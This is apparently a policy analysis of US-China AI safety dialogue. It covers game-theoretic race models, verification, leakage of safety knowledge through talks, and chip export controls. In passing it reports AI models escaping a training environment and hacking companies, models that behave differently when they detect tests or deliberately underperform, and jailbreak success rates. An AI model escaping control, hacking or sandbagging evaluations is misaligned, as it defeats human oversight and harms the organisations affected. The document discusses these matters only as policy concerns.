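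It is most sensible to treat different decisions as different games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. This is only the researchers' classification, but it fits the debate well. Critics tend to think about who builds the strongest system first, while policy researchers such as Sheehan tend to think about who tests for what. One side may benefit from containing agents even if its rival doesn't, but may benefit from delaying a release only if the rival delays too. The temptation to build superintelligence may be too strong to resist, whatever the rival does.

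The two countries may also be in different positions. If racing alone is worth 3 to Washington and 5 to Beijing, Beijing will race, and Washington should too once it knows this. This is often what critics really suspect. Their suspicion is a reason for Washington not to be careful first and hope that Beijing follows, but it is not a reason to avoid talks, which might help confirm or refute it.

### How much danger it takes

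The payoffs depend above all on how dangerous racing is. In an example from *The Manhattan Trap*, an American government thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance of losing control. It also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will go ahead if the United States holds back, and it considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as a loss of control. A government that cares only about its own survival will then build the system. Reliable information could lower its estimate for China to below 10 percent, in which case it would hold back.

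*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) presents a harsher game. In each round, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, and even mutual racing scores higher than mutual care, 2 against 1. The only reason to be careful is that racing adds to the players' risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, two careful players can expect 59 points each, and two reckless ones 68 points multiplied by their chance of survival, so mutual care is better only if the risk from racing exceeds about 13 percent. Leaders who sincerely put the risk at 5 percent would rather race together than be careful together. This is why it matters that there is evidence Chinese institutions tend to rank loss of control as a distant problem.

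Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, worked out a much fuller model. Two firms each choose how fast to develop AI, from a standstill to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed fraction *g* of full speed. Whenever the leading model is ahead of safety research, both firms run the risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. Fudenberg and Koh boil the danger of racing down to a single number, the effective hazard, and compare it with two cutoffs:

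- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), lasting restraint is impossible, because either firm gains by breaking away.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)α, mutual racing and mutual restraint are both stable, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects of the other.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, an all-out race is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

If α is 2, β is 1 and safety research moves at half speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In one example the effective hazard is 0.9, which falls between them. A leading firm facing a rival that always races earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races immediately. Racing earns only about 1.5 percent more, but that is enough to keep the race going.

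They also let each firm keep its newest model secret for a fixed time before releasing it. When the danger is low, restraint fails no matter how short the delay is. In the middle range, restraint survives only if the delay is short, because a long delay lets a cheating firm build a large lead before its rival can respond. When the danger is high enough, restraint can survive any delay, though a race is still possible. As in the simple game, information about a rival therefore matters most in the middle range.

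Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. But they modelled firms that want profits, and governments that fear each other's armies may behave differently. Nobody has measured the effective hazard of the real race, so the model can't show which camp is right. It does show that "China will always cheat" and "both sides want to survive" are claims about payoffs, and that each is true at some levels of danger.

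### Whether talks supply the right information

Even in the trust dilemma, information helps only if it is accurate, and a racing country has a motive to mislead. With the payoffs above, a racing country gets 3 if its rival is careful and 2 if its rival races, so it wants its rival to be careful. A careful country wants the same. Either kind of country will therefore claim to be careful, so the claim alone is no evidence that it is.

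Talks help only if a careful country can do something in the meeting that a racing country finds hard to imitate. Suppose Washington initially thinks Beijing is equally likely to be careful or racing. A careful Beijing always makes a good impression, and a racing Beijing does so in a fraction *f* of cases. After a good impression, the probability that Beijing is careful is 1/(1 + *f*). If *f* is a quarter, the probability is 80 percent, and care becomes the better choice for Washington. If *f* is a half or more, the probability is at most two-thirds, and Washington should keep racing however well the meeting went.

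Sheehan's argument depends mainly on how large *f* is in practice. Understanding is hard to fake in front of experts. A delegate who has never seen a test for models that evade control will struggle to explain why such a test gave a misleading result. But a country can understand a risk thoroughly and race anyway. In American labs, for example, some of the people most worried about AI are building it. So a good impression is strong evidence of competence but much weaker evidence of restraint.

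A bad impression may be more informative. If Chinese specialists can't describe how their labs test for a danger, the labs are probably not testing for it. An American official would then know which methods to explain, or which Chinese models to worry about.

Such talks work only if both sides send the right people. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), which supports official talks, concedes that scepticism about them is appropriate, since the 2024 Geneva meeting brought no meaningful progress. MacCarthy and Schonander blame a mismatch between political and technical counterparts at that meeting. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, called the Geneva effort "shambolic" and said the two sides had arrived with different expectations about the agenda. An American who left Geneva thinking that China knew nothing about AI safety might only have met the wrong Chinese officials.

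MacCarthy and Schonander want each delegation to pair senior officials with technical experts. That is good advice, because experts can show what China understands, but only officials with real authority can say what it will do. Lack of authority is a bigger problem in Track II talks. Edelman told Brookings that their participants "are not the government" and that governments keep "total deniability". This makes it easier to explore ideas, but it also means that a Chinese professor's assurances don't commit the Chinese government.

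Washington could learn some of this from public sources, without any talks. Thorbecke cites a finding by Concordia AI that only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported safety test results with any release over the past year. A meeting might reveal whether the other five run tests and keep the results private or don't run them. That would be useful, but it is less than the promise of "visibility" suggests and a poor reason for a summit.

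Defenders who justify the talks to Congress as intelligence-gathering may also make them less useful for that purpose. Chu asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". A Chinese security official who read that remark would presumably tell the next delegation to say as little as possible.

Some information does have to reach China, however. In the trust dilemma, Beijing takes care only if it thinks Washington probably will too, so American officials have to show that American labs test their models and act on the results. They don't have to show how to build the models. Defenders need the talks to convey evidence of safety practices without revealing technical methods, and critics doubt that anyone can reliably separate the two.

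### What verification can check so far

Verification would avoid the problem of good impressions because it is based on what a country has done. Dong thinks cooperation should come before rebuilding trust. During the Cold War, the superpowers used satellites, seismic monitoring and inspections so that neither had to rely on the other's good intentions, and Dong wants similar methods for AI. It is mildly encouraging that a scholar at Tsinghua argues this in public, but the Chinese government might still refuse to admit inspectors.

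Verification is helpful but optional for Sheehan's purposes, whereas an agreement on restraint comes close to requiring it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a state that holds back alone could end up at a strategic disadvantage. The study draws on a literature review and eighteen expert interviews to describe six layers of checks that could compensate for each other's weaknesses, but it reports that researchers have yet to examine many implementation questions in any detail.

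Large-scale hardware is the easiest thing to check. A frontier training run needs an enormous data centre, and satellites can detect one under construction. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI report, Scher and Thiergart (2024) accept that many of the ideal technical tools don't exist yet, but argue that access can often make up for their absence. Inspectors who can walk into a data centre need less sophisticated technology than analysts who have to judge it from outside. The obstacle is political, because inspections would be a far bigger step than the dialogue and incident line in the governments' September 2026 announcements.

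Software can provide some further evidence. Dong describes tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Dong also describes cryptographic methods that can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing the model's weights or data. Independent testers can repeat one another's safety evaluations. With these methods, a Chinese lab might be able to prove to American officials that it ran an agreed test on a particular model before releasing it.

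It would be much harder to prove that the lab had no stronger model in reserve, and Fudenberg and Koh's hidden models rely on this difficulty. It would also be hard to prove that the model was safe. Dong warns that models are opaque, change quickly and may behave differently when they recognise a test, so a safety certificate may mean little within a few months.

The nuclear comparison fails on verification. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors told types of missile apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Trained experts on either side could check the reading against an objective standard. The paper finds no equivalent for AI. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, might eventually provide one, but its methods do not yet give evidence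 that all experts would accept.

Better checks may also reveal too much. *The Manhattan Trap* draws on research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring must reveal enough to show compliance without revealing so much that it threatens a state's security. AI is a difficult case because civilian and military systems look alike and run on the same chips. The paper therefore argues that controlling AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but that controlling superintelligence projects is more promising because their size should make them stand out. A country could also limit what monitoring reveals by keeping its largest training clusters away from the computers that run its military AI.

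This hope depends on superintelligence requiring a few huge, visible sites. The paper concedes that developers might learn to spread training across many smaller data centres, or find methods that need far less computing power. Inspectors would then have much less to look for.

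## Keeping exchanges narrow to limit leakage

Inspections are an obvious way for secrets to leak, but ordinary conversations about AI safety can leak them too. A Chinese engineer who learns how an American lab keeps its models obedient may then be able to build a more useful model. This can happen without anyone lying or breaking a promise, so defenders of engagement can't answer the concern by saying that talks don't need trust. They usually answer by proposing to keep exchanges narrow, discussing only the parts of AI safety that help a rival least. That works only if people can separate safety from capability well enough, and if the remaining topics are still worth a meeting.

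### How safety knowledge turns into capability

*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is a commentary from RAND, a think tank with a long history of work for the US military. It favours some engagement with China but also explains how safety work can help a rival.

Some techniques are directly dual use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Developers use this to teach models to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes models better at following instructions, which is a large part of what makes them useful. The same training can instil Communist Party ideology as easily as respect for freedom and equality.

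Developers can also repurpose safety work. A test of whether a model can hack into computers needs a set of targets and a way of scoring success. A developer can use both to train a model to hack better, by letting it practise on the targets and rewarding it whenever it gets in. An American who shares a good hacking test is therefore also sharing training material.

Other safety research produces insights that help capability only later. Interpretability researchers look inside a model mainly to check that it is safe. RAND notes that in a few cases their discoveries have inspired new designs for the basic building blocks of AI systems. The new systems were more efficient but no safer, and efficiency is especially valuable to Chinese developers who can't buy enough advanced chips. In *Topics for track IIs*, a brief for IAPS, Guest and Williams (2024) give the example of interpretability work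 that seems to have helped researchers increase the amount of text a model can take in at once. Leaks like this are the hardest to prevent because nobody in the meeting knows they are happening.

A delegate can also reveal what a country's models can do without explaining how to build them. Guest and Williams call this "unintended capabilities disclosure". If an American mentions that a lab has started testing for a particular danger, the listeners may infer that the lab's models are close to posing that danger. If a delegation keeps bringing up AI-enabled cyberattacks, the other side may guess that the delegation has seen something alarming in an unreleased model. A rival could use such hints to decide where to invest or which weak points to attack.

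This is awkward for defenders because the talks they want would reveal similar information. Sheehan's safety in parallel relies on each country seeing what precautions the other takes, and precautions are a clue to capabilities. Guest and Williams avoid the problem by counting as leakage only what a government did not intend to disclose. That makes sense for official talks, since the US government can decide beforehand what to reveal, but in a Track II meeting a professor or a lab employee may make that decision. It is also unclear whether revealing capabilities makes an AI race more dangerous. Guest and Williams cite one formal model in which it does, and a later one in which it does only if a small lead makes a big difference to who wins.

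Talks may teach China little that it wouldn't learn anyway. Training on human feedback is an old, published method that Chinese labs already use, so only unpublished refinements are worth guarding. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, argue that a dialogue adds little to existing leakage, because researchers who want to share an insight can already publish it or present it at a conference, and those who think sharing it would be wrong will presumably keep quiet at a dialogue too. American and Chinese researchers also do a good deal of safety research together. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, report that China has been the main source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers since it overtook Britain in 2017, though most American safety papers have no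 foreign co-author.

The argument from Guest, Aird and Heide is reasonable, but it leaves out people who mean to be discreet and slip up. It also doesn't cover espionage, which Guest and Williams explicitly exclude from their own analysis. Travelling to a dialogue might make a delegate easier to spy on, and a harmless agenda won't protect a delegate whose laptop is copied at the hotel. Critics who think the safety community is careless about security may worry about this more than about anything a delegate says in the meeting.

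RAND considers another reply, that Chinese researchers will eventually discover most of the same secrets themselves. It accepts that this is partly true but answers that a lead of even a few months could be important, especially if progress at the leading labs speeds up. By 2026 the lead was not much longer than that. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) puts open-weight models, many of the best of which are Chinese, 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. A leaked technique that saved a rival two months would close a large part of that gap. But a secret that a rival will discover within a year anyway is not worth protecting if doing so greatly reduces safety.

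### Four risks and four kinds of work

Bucknall and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to sort safety research by how risky it is to share. The twenty-two researchers, who include Yoshua Bengio and Scott Singer of Carnegie, looked at four kinds of work that other people had already proposed for international cooperation:

- Verification, including checks on a system's training and hardware.
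- Protocols, meaning agreed procedures and good practice, such as a common definition of an AI incident.
- Infrastructure, meaning computing power and software that safety researchers could share.
- Evaluations, meaning methods of measuring what a model can do and how safe it is.

They then asked to what extent cooperation on each could cause four kinds of harm. It could advance the world's most capable AI, which would bother a country that wanted to be the only one to benefit. It could help the rival more than the country sharing the knowledge, for instance if American labs already used a technique and Chinese labs didn't. It could expose other secrets, such as the weak points of an electricity grid that researchers wanted to protect from AI-enabled hackers. And it could give the rival an opportunity for sabotage or misuse. Their ratings are as follows.

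| | Advances the global frontier | Helps the rival more | Exposes other sensitive information | Gives an opening for harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Minimal/moderate |

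Protocols have the lowest ratings because the people who write them mostly organise existing knowledge. They can agree on what counts as an incident without access to a rival's AI system. The main danger is political. Chinese companies and officials have sometimes used international standards to their own advantage, though Bucknall and colleagues regard this as the exception. Some protocols are more sensitive than the table suggests. A standard for protecting model weights from theft would help both countries, but its drafters would have to avoid revealing weaknesses in their own defences.

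Verification suits narrow exchanges because it checks a claim about a system without improving the system. A method for proving how much computing power a lab used in a training run won't help anyone train a better model. The two sides can also agree beforehand on what they will check. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let each other fly observation aircraft over their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Formal verification, the use of mathematics to prove that a system meets a specification, is riskier because it can uncover properties of the system that its developers didn't know about.

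Verification is rated a higher risk for leaked secrets and sabotage mostly because of hardware and joint design. Building a monitoring device into AI chips might require knowing the chips in detail, and an inspector who visits a data centre to count them will also see its security systems. A rival that helps design a checking method could hide a flaw in it and later use that flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues propose reducing that risk by developing the methods in the open and paying outsiders to find bugs.

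Infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. Researchers could use a shared computing cluster to study how to control AI or to train a model for cyberattacks. A partner might also tamper with the equipment, and connecting it to existing national systems could expose how those systems work. But sharing makes misuse easier to notice, and some infrastructure is fairly harmless, such as Inspect, a software platform from Britain's AI Security Institute for testing models.

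Evaluations are difficult to share safely because techniques for finding out the most a model can do can also be used to make it do more. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks. This helps testers find abilities that a plain question would miss, but some developers now also write the instruction into the prompts of their reasoning models. Tests also give developers a score to improve, which would help someone deliberately trying to build a dangerous model. And seriously testing whether a model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks requires specialist knowledge that governments don't want to spread.

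The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, and they depend on how carefully people choose the topics. Bucknall and colleagues rate verification and protocols partly on the assumption that participants will avoid the sensitive parts. Their rating for evaluations covers hacking and weapons tests, though they point out that tests for false or biased answers would reveal much less. The table therefore compares a cautious version of verification with a less cautious version of evaluation. A narrow exchange on testing might be safer than the ratings imply, and a badly planned one on chip monitoring could be riskier.

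Bucknall and colleagues also assessed only risks. They say they did not investigate the benefits of cooperating in each area or try to settle which areas are most suitable, so a low risk rating doesn't show that a subject is worth discussing. They add that their ratings are no reason to avoid working together on infrastructure or evaluations.

The Singapore Consensus cites Bucknall and colleagues for a stronger claim than their paper establishes. It says that safety research is often an area of mutual interest, at least outside sensitive intellectual property, and that sharing much of it serves everyone "at little to no competitive cost". Bengio helped to lead the document, which had more than a hundred contributors from thirteen countries, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. But Bucknall and colleagues found low risks in two of four areas, and they left out the benefits,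 which mutual interest depends on.

### What defenders would keep back

Several defenders would rather discuss evaluations with the most dangerous parts left out than keep them off the agenda, which would be the simplest response to those ratings. Scott Singer seems to have become more willing to discuss them over time. In *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, Singer (2024) advised Britain to check whether any technical safety exchange might improve China's AI, and recommended three ideas from the scientists' Venice statement that were unlikely to do so: preparing for emergencies, a framework for assuring that models are safe, and research on verification.

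In May 2026, on the eve of the Beijing summit, Singer (2026) argued in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the American and Chinese governments should start with testing. Singer explained that China had begun to invest more in safety. Shanghai AI Laboratory had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results were similar to Anthropic's. Americans give away less when they explain a method to people who have already built something like it.

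Singer would let the two sides discuss how best to organise red teams. But neither side would explain how it prompts models to disclose sensitive data, or share the specialised knowledge that developers feed into models in dual-use fields such as biology. AI companies would help the US government decide what is safe to say, because they know their own products best. Singer recognises that companies have interests of their own. A company might well describe a method as too dangerous to share when it was only commercially valuable.

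A month earlier, Knight and Singer (2026) had proposed a more general rule in the Foreign Affairs article *America and China Can Make AI Safer*. Under this rule, which they applied to several kinds of safety work, the two countries would share how they look for risks but keep the specifics of what they find to themselves.

| Kind of work | What the two sides could discuss | What they would keep back |
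|---|---|---|
| Red teams | How to set up experiments, and how to use language models as testers | Specific tactics for making a model misbehave |
| Laboratory studies of whether AI helps people make dangerous substances | Laboratory security, and harmless experiments that can stand in for dangerous ones | How experts get a model to help, and the biological or chemical knowledge involved |
| Safeguards | Content filters, limits on what a model may do, and restrictions on its use | Methods that need access to the model's inner workings |

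The rule works best for the laboratory study. Researchers with different levels of expertise try to make a substance, some with an AI model's help and some with only published literature, and the organisers compare the results. Chinese and American scientists could discuss how to run such a study safely without anyone learning how to make a weapon.

The rule is harder to apply to red teaming. If American experts explain how to use one language model to find weaknesses in another, a Chinese team will be better able to test its own models and also to attack American ones. Knight and Singer would withhold specific tactics, so in practice they separate general methods from specific ones, and people can disagree about where a method becomes specific. Sometimes the other country needs the finding itself, for example when an AI agent has escaped, so a channel for reporting incidents would have to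 be an exception to the rule.

Guest and Williams would share technical details of tests for "evasive" capabilities, which help a model escape human oversight, but not of tests for "offensive" ones, such as knowledge of how to build bioweapons. Testers often make a model more likely to show the ability they are looking for, so sharing an offensive test could teach a rival how to build a model with offensive capabilities. It is harder to see how a country could use a model's ability to escape its own developers as a weapon against others.

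That distinction made more sense in 2024 than it does now. The OpenAI models that escaped in July 2026 went on to hack two companies. To copy itself to someone else's server, a model may need many of a human hacker's skills. Guest and Williams saw part of the problem when they warned that tests of whether a model can replicate on its own might help people build better AI agents for any purpose.

Guest and colleagues at IAPS also recommend that dialogue organisers set clear guidelines against sharing technical specifics, choose participants who are likely to follow them, and focus the agenda on conceptual questions. Organisers might leave out researchers who work at the frontier of AI capabilities, unless a dialogue needs them. This would reduce leakage, but those researchers often know most about how new models fail. Leaving them out makes it harder for each side to judge what the other understands,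 and making that judgement was the main reason for holding talks without trust.

Guest and colleagues also worry that people who hear how dangerous AI could be will mainly conclude that it is powerful and want their own side to have it first. They report that they and people they know have repeatedly seen this reaction. They suggest keeping discussion on safety and spending little time on military applications. This is the closest any defender comes to answering the objection that warning people about AI also shows them its value, though a chairperson has little control over what delegates conclude afterward.

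A considerable advantage of these limits is that Washington doesn't have to trust China to observe them, because American delegates can decide for themselves what to say. If Chinese delegates share more technical detail than the guidelines allow, the United States only learns more. The limits are much better suited to exchanges of information than to joint projects, where a partner can also tamper with what the two sides build.

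Sheehan offers a test for borderline techniques. If a technique would make a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, he writes, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. The principle is sensible, but nobody can measure safety or capability precisely enough to apply it as a formula. It also leaves out who already has the technique. If American labs use it and Chinese labs don't, the whole capability gain from sharing it goes to China. And a technique that passes Sheehan's test could still increase total danger if it led people to use AI much more.

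### The nuclear locks that Moscow got and Pakistan didn't

Defenders often cite a Cold War precedent for sharing. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. An accidental or rogue Soviet launch would have been a catastrophe for Americans too, so they benefited from making their main enemy's weapons harder to misuse.

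It also helped that the early locks were simple enough for Americans to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons, as Bucknall and colleagues point out. RAND adds that American and Soviet experts had dealt with each other before, which made it easier to cooperate when an opportunity came.

The Soviet case is good evidence that a country can gain by helping a bitter rival with safety, but weaker evidence for sharing most AI safety techniques. A Soviet engineer who understood the lock could control a warhead better but could not make it more powerful, whereas training on human feedback changes how well the model works. The closest AI equivalents to the lock are tools outside the model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers. Knight and Singer, who also cite the Cold War precedent, treat such tools as safe to discuss.

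The United States did not share the locks with Pakistan because American policymakers feared that if Pakistan had more control over its weapons, it would keep them closer to launch readiness, and the overall risk would rise. This supports the critics because it shows that making each weapon safer can still make a country more dangerous.

However, RAND also thinks that a lack of earlier contact hindered sharing with Pakistan and China, even though circumstances tended to favour it. That supports talking to Chinese AI experts now, before there is anything important to share. RAND suggests this contact could be very modest, such as attending the same meetings and repeating points of agreement.

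American officials could have had the same fear about the Soviet Union, so the two decisions don't establish a general rule about giving safety technology to rivals. In each case, officials had to guess what a particular government would do once it had more control over its weapons, and they would have to make the same guess about China and AI.

### When safer systems get used more

RAND compares helping Chinese organisations with AI safety to giving them seatbelts and brakes, which might help them to "drive faster and more dangerously". If AI becomes more reliable, people will trust it with more important work, including military work. China might become a stronger competitor, or give its armed forces systems that are slightly safer but still unreliable, which could start a crisis. It might also have larger accidents that affect other countries.

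The Singapore Consensus unintentionally supports this objection. To encourage investment in safety research, it argues that worries about reliability and security are among the main obstacles to the adoption of AI agents. If that is true, easing those worries will lead to wider adoption.

Suppose, for example, that a safety technique reduces the risk from each use of an AI system by 25 percent, but people respond by using the system 40 percent more. The total risk is then 0.75 × 1.40 = 1.05 times what it was before, a 5 percent increase. Total risk stays the same if use rises by one third, since 0.75 × 4/3 = 1, and falls if use rises by less than that.

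More generally, if a technique removes a fraction *r* of the risk per use, it does harm overall when use rises by more than *r*/(1 − *r*). For a technique that removes 10 percent of the risk, that threshold is a rise of about 11 percent. Use would have to more than double to outweigh a technique that removes half the risk, and grow to more than ten times its original level to outweigh one that removes 90 percent. The objection is therefore strongest against modest safety improvements, which are probably the most that a cautious exchange can provide.

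Expected harm also depends on what people use the systems for. Suppose that total use stays the same and the technique again reduces the risk per use by 25 percent. But China's armed forces, reassured by the better safety record, come to account for a tenth of the use, in systems where a failure does ten times as much damage. Expected harm is now 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.75 × 10 = 1.425 times what it was. These numbers are also invented, but they show why an American official might worry more about which Chinese institutions adopt safer AI than about how many do.

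The best reply is that only the extra use caused by sharing should count. Chinese companies already deploy models with weak safeguards, and the central government is pressing for rapid adoption. If safety problems aren't slowing them down much, solving some of those problems won't speed them up much. This is fairly convincing for chatbots and office software, but less so for the armed forces, since commanders have good reasons to avoid weapons they can't rely on.

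Another reply is specific to loss of control. The arithmetic holds only if danger grows with use, as it does for car accidents. But the OpenAI models that escaped in July 2026 were in a training environment, where the number of customers doesn't affect the risk. Better containment during training could reduce that risk a good deal without encouraging many people to use AI more. The objection that sharing leads to heavier use is stronger for techniques that make finished products more dependable.

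Keeping the agenda nontechnical doesn't fully avoid the problem. RAND, which recommends nontechnical subjects, admits that some of them could have the same seatbelts-and-brakes effect. A good protocol for managing risk might persuade a cautious Chinese bank or general to start using AI, even though it contains no American secrets.

### Whether the safe topics are worth discussing

Protocols carry little risk because they mostly contain what both sides already know, but for the same reason, participants may not learn much from discussing them. Guest and Williams consider red lines a low-risk topic. They acknowledge, however, that the discussion might be more productive if participants could describe experiments with unreleased models, which is the kind of information their limits are meant to exclude.

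The difficulty is greatest for testing, where the defenders disagree. Sheehan thinks sharing approaches to testing for dangerous new capabilities, such as the ability to discover novel pathogens, could be one of the most valuable results of engagement. Guest and Williams would share tests for evading oversight but treat tests for help with weapons as much more sensitive. Singer would discuss how to organise testing but withhold the tactics. RAND uses a hacking test as an example of safety work that a rival could repurpose, and thinks it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation altogether. Sheehan admits there can be "a fine line" between testing for a capability and building it, and would move to broader approaches if technical exchanges proved too risky.

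This disagreement matters in practice because Bessent has said that the two governments expect to exchange good practice on testing, the subject on which the defenders agree least. Until officials say which tests they mean and how much detail they will share, nobody can be confident that the exchange will leak little.

Some low-risk subjects are still useful. Guest and Williams suggest research on how AI systems behave when they interact with each other. Even simple trading programs caused harm by interacting badly in the 2010 "flash crash", when share prices briefly collapsed. Neither country can solve this problem alone if the systems come from both, and the research is unlikely to make any single model much more capable. Guest and Williams also list methods for detecting unusual behaviour and discouraging models from seeking power. But they concede that many technical safety insights will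 improve capability at least somewhat.

Americans could also learn from China on nontechnical subjects. RAND noted in January 2025 that all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, and suggested that China's experience could help American officials design their own rules. Elmgren and Koh consider China's reporting system underdeveloped, so the lessons may be mostly about what goes wrong. But an American delegation can learn these lessons without revealing anything about American models. Sheehan adds that future breakthroughs in testing may come from Chinese labs, in which case the United States would be the side that gained from technical exchange.

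The safest subjects to discuss are most useful where developers already know what to do but haven't done it. Knight and Singer cite US government research in which standard jailbreaks got harmful answers from DeepSeek's models 94 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for similar American systems. DeepSeek could probably close much of that gap with published methods. The Singapore Consensus says existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. An exchange about how regulators check safeguards might therefore help without revealing new techniques, provided Chinese officials then put pressure on Chinese companies.

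Loss of control is a harder case because nobody yet has all the methods developers would need. The Singapore Consensus gives priority to tests that still work when a model detects them and deliberately performs below its ability. If an American lab found such a test, sharing it could make Chinese models much safer. But to explain how well the test worked, the lab might have to describe the abilities of its own unreleased models, which most of the proposed limits would forbid.

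## Keeping talks apart from chip controls, and what they can achieve

Since the first government meeting on AI, Chinese delegates have often wanted to talk about chips. Some critics think Beijing comes to safety talks mainly to get export controls loosened. Most defenders want to leave chips out of the talks altogether, but that needs some cooperation from Beijing, because Washington can only decide what its own delegates say.

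### Three different aims

An American official might want any of three things from the talks. The easiest is an exchange of information, in which each side describes the risks it has seen and how it tests for them but promises nothing. It is harder to agree on practices, such as a common format for incident alerts or a set of tests that both countries run before releasing a model. A binding limit is the hardest, since it would stop a country from doing something it wanted to do, such as training a model above a certain size.

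People often argue against one aim of talks using evidence about another. Chinese experts may have useful things to say about testing even if China refuses limits on its AI development. A friendly exchange about testing is also not evidence that Beijing would accept limits.

Experts can also think they disagree when they want the same thing. Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on Joe Biden's National Security Council, wrote in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Trump should aim only to create the conditions for a later agreement. In July 2026 MacCarthy and Schonander criticised him for treating the dialogue as a negotiation over limits, but the words they quote about constraints on China come from a passage on why the 2024 nuclear pledge is no template for harder agreements. McGuire does want limits eventually, but for the meetings themselves he and his critics recommend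 nearly the same thing, a dialogue about safety that leaves out export controls.

### The Geneva meeting

Critics and defenders both cite the meeting in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Biden and Xi had agreed to it at their summit in Woodside, California, the previous November, but their governments described its purpose differently from the start. The White House said the two leaders had affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* noted that Xinhua, China's state news agency, was more guarded, and warned that without common objectives the talks could become a "ritual airing of grievances".

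McGuire says the United States sent leading technical experts who outlined the greatest shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. The official record only partly supports this account. Yang Tao, who heads the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, did co-chair the meeting for China, according to Geopolitechs. But the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) also lists China's science ministry, its industry ministry, its main economic planning agency, the Cyberspace Administration and the Party's foreign affairs office. The American leaders also held policy jobs: Tarun Chhabra was the National Security Council's senior director for technology, and Seth Center was the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology.

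A ministry on the list may still have sent a generalist. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that some Americans complained privately that the Chinese delegation was largely diplomats and general policy officials, and that the discussions never seriously addressed frontier risks. McGuire probably simplifies who attended, but he seems to be right about how the discussions went.

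Both sides brought grievances. The American statement raised concerns "over the misuse of AI, including by the PRC", as quoted in PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*. Beijing rebuked Washington over "restrictions and pressure", according to the Associated Press' *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China*, and promoted the UN's role in governing AI. Each government called the exchange constructive. A Project Syndicate commentary that August said the two countries were paying "lip service to dialogue". A few months later, the United States held a meeting of AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China.

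McGuire takes the Geneva talks as evidence that Beijing sees safety talks as a way to catch up in AI. Singer thinks the two sides expected different conversations, and that China's growing investment in safety now makes a better conversation possible. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the choice of delegates. Mark Beall, one of the three Americans who went to Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 to discuss loss of control, wrote in *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, published in Townhall, that Geneva "produced nothing because there was no leverage".

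All of these explanations fit one failed meeting, but they lead to different predictions about the next. If the delegates were the problem, better delegates should have a technical conversation, but if the problem was Beijing's motives, Chinese engineers would arrive with the same complaints about chips. The September 2026 session could have tested these explanations, but the two governments have said very little about what their officials discussed.

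### McGuire's argument

McGuire published his article just before the Beijing summit of May 2026. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Both countries want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and other non-state actors, and in the long run this will take cooperation.
2. For now, Beijing worries more about falling further behind the United States than about what non-state actors might do with a model.
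3. China is only about eight months behind and thinks it can catch up, so it will refuse any limit that would make catching up much harder.
4. If China did sign an agreement, nobody could verify it, and China would be unlikely to keep it.
5. A much longer American lead would change this. Beijing would be frightened enough of American AI to accept limits on its own in return for modest limits on America's.
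6. Washington should therefore tighten export controls as much as possible, and confine any dialogue to safety.

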